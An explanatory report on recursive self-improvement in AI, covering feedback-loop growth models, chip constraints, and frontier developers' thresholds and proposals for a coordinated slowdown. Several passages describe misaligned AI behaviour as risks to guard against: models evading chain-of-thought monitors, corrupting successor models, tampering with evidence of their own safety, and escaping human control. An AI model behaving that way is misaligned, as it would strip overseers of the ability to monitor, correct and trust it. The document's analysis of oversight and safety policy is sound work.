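# Recursive self-improvement in AI: the triggers and coordinated responses that frontier developers propose

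## What recursive self-improvement is and how the feedback would work

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which can then do the same work faster. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time as pure theory. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable models, said that early forms of it had begun in their research departments. Both also proposed ways to monitor the process and, if necessary, to slow it down together with their rivals. The signs to watch for, and how much warning they could give, depend on how the process runs.

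### Definition and stages

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own research, reserves it for the extreme case, an AI system that can design and develop its successor with no human help. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies it to the whole range from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. Ord's usage suits policy questions best, because anyone planning to intervene will want to do so before the extreme case arrives. This report calls the extreme case full recursive self-improvement, in which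 a model builds its successor, that successor builds the next, and no person takes part.

The spectrum between these ends has three commonly recognised stages. In the first, AI assists people. On Anthropic's timeline, researchers began by copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot, and from 2025 coding agents (models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) edited entire files. In the second stage, AI does most of the work under supervision. Agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents, while people set the goals and judge the results. The third stage is full recursive self-improvement. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described this as a system that a person could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and then leave alone. He put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent.

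*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) summarises a finer division by Duan and colleagues, whose five levels run from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. At the upper levels, a system would find its own weaknesses and work out how to fix them, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. The article also reports an objection from Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London. He said that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that it is far harder to create an AI that does research autonomously, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in real-world conditions.

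*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as happening in something like a research organisation, made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres. The common picture of one program rewriting its own code is misleading. The feedback loop is recursive if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for making gains in the next. Heavy use of AI isn't enough to establish that. A company could have AI write all of its code and still have no loop worth worrying about if the new models were no better at research than the previous ones.

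Sceptics argue that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is radically different from creating a process that sustains itself. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares the field to the attempt to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry, which in seventy years has produced many of the components but no living thing. The comparison is a fair warning against treating human-directed improvement as proof that self-sustaining improvement is near. It is less reassuring about human-directed improvement itself, because AI progress could speed up considerably while people remain in control.

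### How a frontier model is made, and who does what

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Its work on a new model starts with research questions, such as whether a different network design or data mix would let a model learn more from the same amount of computing. Researchers write code to test each idea, run a small experiment, and read the result, and they discard most of the ideas.

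The changes that survive go into pretraining, in which large data centres run continuously for months while the model learns to predict text. Most of a model's abilities have traditionally come from this phase. Shorter phases follow, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works especially well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. The last phase is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves. The developer can then deploy the new model internally, often before the public sees it, and the loop closes when staff use it to work on the next model.

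Anthropic divides AI development into engineering and research. In engineering, its model Claude now writes most of the code (more than 80 percent of what the company merged in May 2026), and people set the goal but don't have to specify the method. Claude also helps run training jobs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of them, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it can be merged, but engineers still review code too, and their review has become the bottleneck.

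In research, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a group of Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. The agents scored well, but their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

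The work left to people is mostly judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end, an ability researchers call taste. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce taste, but gives two reasons not to count on models continuing to lack it. The first is that most progress in AI is incremental, a matter of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The second is that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* takes the opposite view, that major improvements requiring new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future. Neither side has a decisive example, and Anthropic's evidence is the company's own description of itself.

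Other developers describe a similar division of labour in less detail. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as using code-executing agents to help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google told the same inquiry that AI plays a part in almost all of its coding, technical design and research ideation, "to different degrees depending on the task". All three companies seem to be somewhere in the middle stage, with the boundary moving.

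### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord traces a little-known line of mathematical models of this idea through the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, from 1985 into the early 2000s. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky probably coined the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in 2001.

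Good's "unquestionably" has not held up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later modelled the speed of improvement as the optimization power applied to a system divided by the system's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) analysed two versions of that ratio. If a system's power to improve itself rises with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, growth settles towards a steady rate without an explosion. A machine that can design its successor is therefore not sufficient for an intelligence explosion. How quickly the next improvement gets harder matters just as much, and current models are attempts to quantify this.

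### The feedback model

Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty authors including researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces even better systems.

The AI research workforce could become very large. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one benchmark, models working on research tasks of up to eight hours produced around 500,000 tokens each. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction. This estimate describes a possible future workforce, because it assumes models that are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

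Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show when such a workforce would keep speeding up and when it would slow down as good ideas ran out. Suppose one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

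The general form comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI software, which means everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data, code. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ is the return to effort. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the pace; duplicated work and poor coordination push λ down. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves. While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI supplies all of the effort on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of E gives

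growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually express this through the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, slows if it is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if it is exactly 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the same equation and condition, and calls the evidence inconclusive but acceleration plausible enough to prepare for.

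An example shows how much depends on small differences in r. Suppose β = 1, so r equals λ, and the first doubling of A takes six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the recent pace of software progress. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.87 when r = 1.2 and 1.15 when r = 0.8.

| Doubling of A | Months at r = 1.2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.8 |
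|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Time to reach 16 times the starting level | 19.7 | 24.0 | 29.9 |

The columns start out close together, and it takes a couple of doublings before they look like different futures.

Chan and colleagues take their values for r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated it from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At those values, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last, and if the first takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times its original pace after roughly a year and a half. The data suggest acceleration but don't rule out a fizzle, because two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, and the widest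 runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

Software could improve quickly even if the feedback loop eventually fizzles out. Forethought works through a case in which r is below 1 but full automation has already cut software's doubling time to a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

The equation also has a well-known defect, which is that it can make A infinite in a finite time. At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. His own correction accounts for what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. A new model has to exist before it can help build the next, and frontier training runs can take three months or more. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than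 exponential, but A cannot become infinite in a finite time. Developers could lower that minimum. Forethought gives the example of a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, which a company could split between making the run three times shorter and training the model with ten times as much effective computing.

The equation also leaves out how able each researcher is and counts only how many there are. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

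All of this assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers who have modelled the earlier stages, combine two routes by which better software affects further software progress. Existing algorithms directly make new ones easier or harder to discover, and better algorithms also make models more capable, which speeds up research. Progress sustains its own acceleration when a 1 percent rise in A increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 percent through both routes combined. The strength of the route through the models is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can hold back the whole loop. The researchers' rough calibration suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

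### Why a fixed supply of chips weakens the loop

The supply of chips may limit this feedback. To find out whether an idea works, a researcher has to train a model, usually a small one, and that takes computing power. New chip factories and data centres take years to build. If software improves much faster than that, the number of automated researchers multiplies while the supply of chips for their experiments stays roughly the same. The automated researchers also run on chips, which the developer then can't use for experiments or for training the next model.

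This breaks the equation's assumption that E grows in proportion to A. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the automated researchers on fixed chips raises useful research effort by 62 percent, instead of the 100 percent in the simple model. E then grows as A^0.7, and acceleration requires 0.7λ, rather than λ, to exceed β. An r of 1.2 becomes 0.84, so progress that was accelerating now slows, with each doubling taking about 12 percent longer than the last.

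The same effect shows up on a smaller scale today. In a staff note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, points out that research and development depends on computing power as well as labour, so making researchers twice as productive does not double the pace of progress. The note offers a guess that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Anthropic makes a related point with Amdahl's law, the computing rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

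Forethought describes several ways around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power; if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment runs and stop it once the answer is clear. Research could also shift towards prompting, fine-tuning and the software tools built around a model, which need little computing power.

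Whether these are enough depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier, which outsiders can't currently determine. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is, say, at least one hundredth the size of the largest training run. Better algorithms then reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but the developer uses the same gains to train a bigger model, and the experiments have to grow to match. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is not possible under that condition. They call the evidence on whether the condition holds mixed.

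The historical estimates of r have the same problem, because they come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. Some of the gains credited to better research may have come from more chips. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, gives large gains at large scale and fairly small ones at small scale, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have got much less out of it. Once Forethought held hardware constant, it cut its best guess for r from a range of about 1 to 4 to a range of about 0.5 to 2, which includes the critical value of 1. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have been substantial, and counting them would push r up. Fixed chips make a runaway loop less likely than the simple model implies, but nobody has shown that they prevent one.

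### The parts of a plan to intervene

Any scheme for stepping in has to settle what somebody will watch, what will set off action, and what the action will be. Forethought offered an early example in 2025. Developers would measure the pace of software progress, and would avoid building systems that push it past an agreed limit, such as five times the recent rate, until they had specified precautions in place. Those precautions included security strong enough to resist state hackers, monitoring to stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and outside approval for the most consequential decisions. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims, or uses means, its developers did not intend.)

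A trigger could be based on the pace of progress, the share of research that AI carries out, a model's score on tests of research skill, or signs of misbehaviour. Pace alone makes a poor alarm early on. In the worked example, at r = 1.2, the second doubling takes about three weeks less than the first. The research group Epoch estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. An error that large would hide the start of an acceleration.

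A trigger is a condition that people agree on beforehand and that starts a review, a delay or a halt when it is met. A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do. It avoids the need to measure the speed of the whole field, but it provides less evidence about whether AI improvements are speeding up further improvements.

The feedback model suggests where developers could intervene. A cap on a developer's computing power for capability research would limit experiments. A waiting period before a new model may work on its successor would lengthen the generation time. Ord mentions monthly speed limits on capability and enforced pauses at set levels. Anthropic adds that a credible pause needs rules for what ends it and who decides whether the conditions have been met. A company that pauses while its rivals continue will want both sets of rules in writing.

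## The first approach: each developer sets its own thresholds

The oldest approach is for each company to write its own rules. A developer names in advance the abilities it would consider dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises to apply certain safeguards once a model has one of them. METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

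Most of the thresholds concern weapons and hacking. Six of the twelve companies also set thresholds for AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Magic, a developer of coding models. Research is not harmful in itself, so these thresholds need a different justification. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new abilities and risks could appear faster than the company's oversight can catch them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring on every other danger on the company's list.

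The table uses Anthropic's text of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025, and METR's comparison for the other three companies.

| Company | Level | Test | Promised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI | Critical | Either "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards and security controls |
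| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Either models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, plausibly owing in large part to automation | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and published Risk Reports; a delay only under conditions that depend on rivals |
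| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for machine learning R&D | Abilities at which a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Mitigations, with conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Meta | None for AI research | – | – |
| xAI | None for AI research | – | – |

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In December 2023, OpenAI began with a trial framework that gave each model a risk score. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. Self-improvement was then part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. The April 2025 version made it a separate category because OpenAI had come to see a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in capabilities as a distinct and possibly irreversible risk.

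At OpenAI's High level, AI is equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI measures the gain against what the same researchers could do in 2024, so the bar doesn't rise as staff get used to working with AI. It treats High largely as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it would need at Critical.

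However, the only safeguards OpenAI lists for High ability in self-improvement are security controls, which mainly protect a model from theft and tampering. For High ability in hacking, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model that reached High in self-improvement alone could therefore keep working on its successor without any new limit under that entry.

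At Critical, a model is "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough. The leading indicator, which would appear before the dangerous speed-up, is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator, which would appear only once the speed-up is under way, is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for "several" months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, and its example of a fifth of the time is four weeks, which implies a usual interval of about 20 weeks. OpenAI doesn't specify how it would recognise a superhuman research scientist, or how many months count as "several". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that a fivefold test is too permissive when Anthropic uses a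 twofold one.

OpenAI can end the halt at Critical once it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Its general rule for Critical models then requires it to have those safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends what protection a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

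OpenAI may soon replace this text. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest public one.

### Anthropic's changing threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its AI research threshold, which shows how difficult it is to write one. Its first policy had none. The company added one in October 2024, for systems that could significantly advance AI development, and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher level required "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of algorithms.

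If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had therefore promised reports on the risk of sabotage for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

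Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new automated R&D threshold was two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, compressed into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress, which is the more demanding test because progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' productivity.

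The July 2026 text, version 3.4, gives an example of a doubled pace. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, and an 18-fold gain would fall well short.

To meet Anthropic's threshold, the pace must be double the rate the company would expect, and also double the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. A recovery from a slow period doesn't count. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

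The July revision also settled how to treat AI assistance that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose slower growth in computing power would halve the pace of progress, but AI assistance doubles it again. The AI-attributable acceleration, meaning how many times faster progress runs because of AI's contribution, is twofold, but the observed pace hasn't changed. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the two effects might continue to offset each other, leaving the trend without any acceleration. This suits a test meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching this part of the threshold.

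Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed, regardless of the pace of progress, if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, might be sensible.

Anthropic's planned safeguards at this level include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The company also plans systematic assessments of how Claude behaves. Another goal was for internal testing to find ways around Claude's safeguards better than outside bug hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded this goal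 as complete on 6 October 2026.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are considerably more demanding. Under these, a developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that neither hackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including its chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence of their own safety, since by then those systems might be doing much of the analysis.

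Whether any model has reached the threshold is disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the wording in Anthropic's stock-market filing had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" by 10 November.

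### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called critical capability levels. To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need for each. Version 3.0, which METR's December 2025 comparison covers, has separate sets of levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. A model could therefore require safeguards because of its research ability, even if it showed no sign of pursuing aims of its own. Google is one of six companies in the comparison that set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

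In the same comparison, Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the danger, but the threshold depends on whether the model would uniquely enable a threat scenario on the company's list. xAI covers malicious use and loss of control. Some dangers of automated research might fall under loss of control, but neither company names a level of research ability that would call for a response, even if a model took over most of its research.

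### The case for company thresholds

A company can adopt this approach without a treaty, a regulator or the consent of its rivals. Anthropic, for example, had a policy in place eight months before the Seoul summit. Each developer can also revise its tests as it learns, which matters because these first attempts at a definition are rough.

Deciding in advance also ties action to evidence. A company that defines a dangerous level of capability before any of its models comes close will find it harder to explain away a test result showing that level once it has a product to sell. OpenAI describes a similar purpose in its statement on critical cyber capabilities, saying it wanted a guide for recognising progress and planning its response as new abilities emerged.

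The best evidence that this can work comes from OpenAI's response to a model's hacking ability, for which its framework calls for the same halt at the Critical level. In August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. It paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, held back its largest planned run of such training, and kept much of its Astra work on hold until that work could meet a stricter security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

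OpenAI acted before it was certain and slowed valuable work, which is more than sceptics of voluntary promises might have expected. But a hacking incident involving other OpenAI models had already put the company under pressure, so the threshold doesn't fully explain its response. OpenAI also chose which work to pause and decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

Company policies have also influenced the law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice asks for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

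The promises about self-improvement seem to fall largely outside this legal backing. To meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI published a separate document in May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It sets a lower bar for severe harm than the *Preparedness Framework* does: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. It places self-improvement under loss of control, which has three tiers:

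- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations.
- At tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the text in which it writes out its reasoning.
- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

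None of the tiers measures the pace of AI progress, and none carries an automatic halt. OpenAI instead promises not to deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds enough mitigation. The halt at Critical remains in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach and which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. Both companies have kept their most specific commitments on self-improvement in their own documents, which they can change.

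Developers also decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds, at least initially. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and hacking, but none for self-improvement. Anthropic now requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but Anthropic still decides whether to proceed.

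### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than any of its current promises. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company can make its own models safe without making the world much safer. If a careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely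 enough to prepare for.

The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite from inside the company, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had said explicitly that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That weakens the case for dropping the pledge early, because Anthropic could have kept it until a rival forced a decision. But a promise that a company expects to abandon under pressure falsely reassures outsiders, and the new text is at least a more accurate guide to what Anthropic would do.

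Anthropic now promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated R&D threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. It will then delay until its precautions match or exceed theirs. Anthropic says it remains free to pause at other times and would "strongly consider" doing so.

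Neither promise would apply in a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards. Both promises also require good evidence about what other companies are doing in private, so they wouldn't apply if Anthropic were uncertain about this. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its own models add little to the risk that others already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. This requirement makes it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly, but it doesn't slow any company's development.

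Anthropic itself doubts that company policies can solve this. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work by voluntary agreement until governments set up such oversight.

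## Anthropic's proposal: a verifiable slowdown and a waiting period

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own in February 2026 and spent the rest of the year arguing for coordinated ways to slow down. In June it argued in general terms for being able to pause. By the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress for a specific limit on the speed of self-improvement and arguing against a pause.

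### The June proposal: an option to slow down

*When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, mostly describes how much of Anthropic's research Claude already does. In its last third, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic describe three possible futures and what they would want to be able to do about them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the publication arguably more important than the company's public dispute with the US government that month.

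In one possible future, AI progress stalls. Trends that now look exponential may flatten, more data and computing power may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity may run short. Favaro and Clark would still expect large changes, because the economy has barely absorbed existing models. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and patching them became the bottleneck. This future would give governments the most time to adapt, but Favaro and Clark consider it unlikely because nothing they can measure has levelled off yet.

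Anthropic thinks the evidence points to a second future, in which AI does most of the development work under human direction. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government could use the same productivity to watch its whole population, and anyone could use it to run manipulation campaigns.

In the remaining future, full recursive self-improvement, computing power would set the pace of AI development, and people would mostly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark are least certain about what would happen to alignment, the work of making models pursue what their developers intend. Very capable models might solve problems that people haven't, or might have the sense to stop. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as each model builds the next, until people lose control. They add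 that people may not be able to build the tools that would show which of these was happening, which is a good reason to want extra time before handing over the research.

Anthropic concludes that an effective slowdown would probably be good. But a slowdown that only let the least careful developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, so the company asks for the option to slow down or temporarily pause, without claiming that it is time to do so. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. If the systems for this existed, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause, provided that the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

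Even detecting violations, a lower standard than verifying compliance, would be harder than in conventional arms control. A developer can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. Chips and data centres also have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continued its work could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent, but concedes that such inspection regimes, and the trust behind them, took decades to build.

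Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. It quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who did not believe the call to slow down was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. His suspicion was reasonable given what Anthropic had published by then. The company had promised to act only once somebody had built a verification system, and had offered research and meetings to help build one. Anthropic also repeated its argument that a pause by one developer would achieve little.

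### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of several rival companies took up the same idea in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Reuters, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative.

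The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the employees did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also named no trigger or preferred speed. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its models after officials examined its capabilities.

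Because the request was modest, people with very different views could sign. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers are in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposes stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. The signatures are evidence of wide support for preparation, but not for a slowdown itself.

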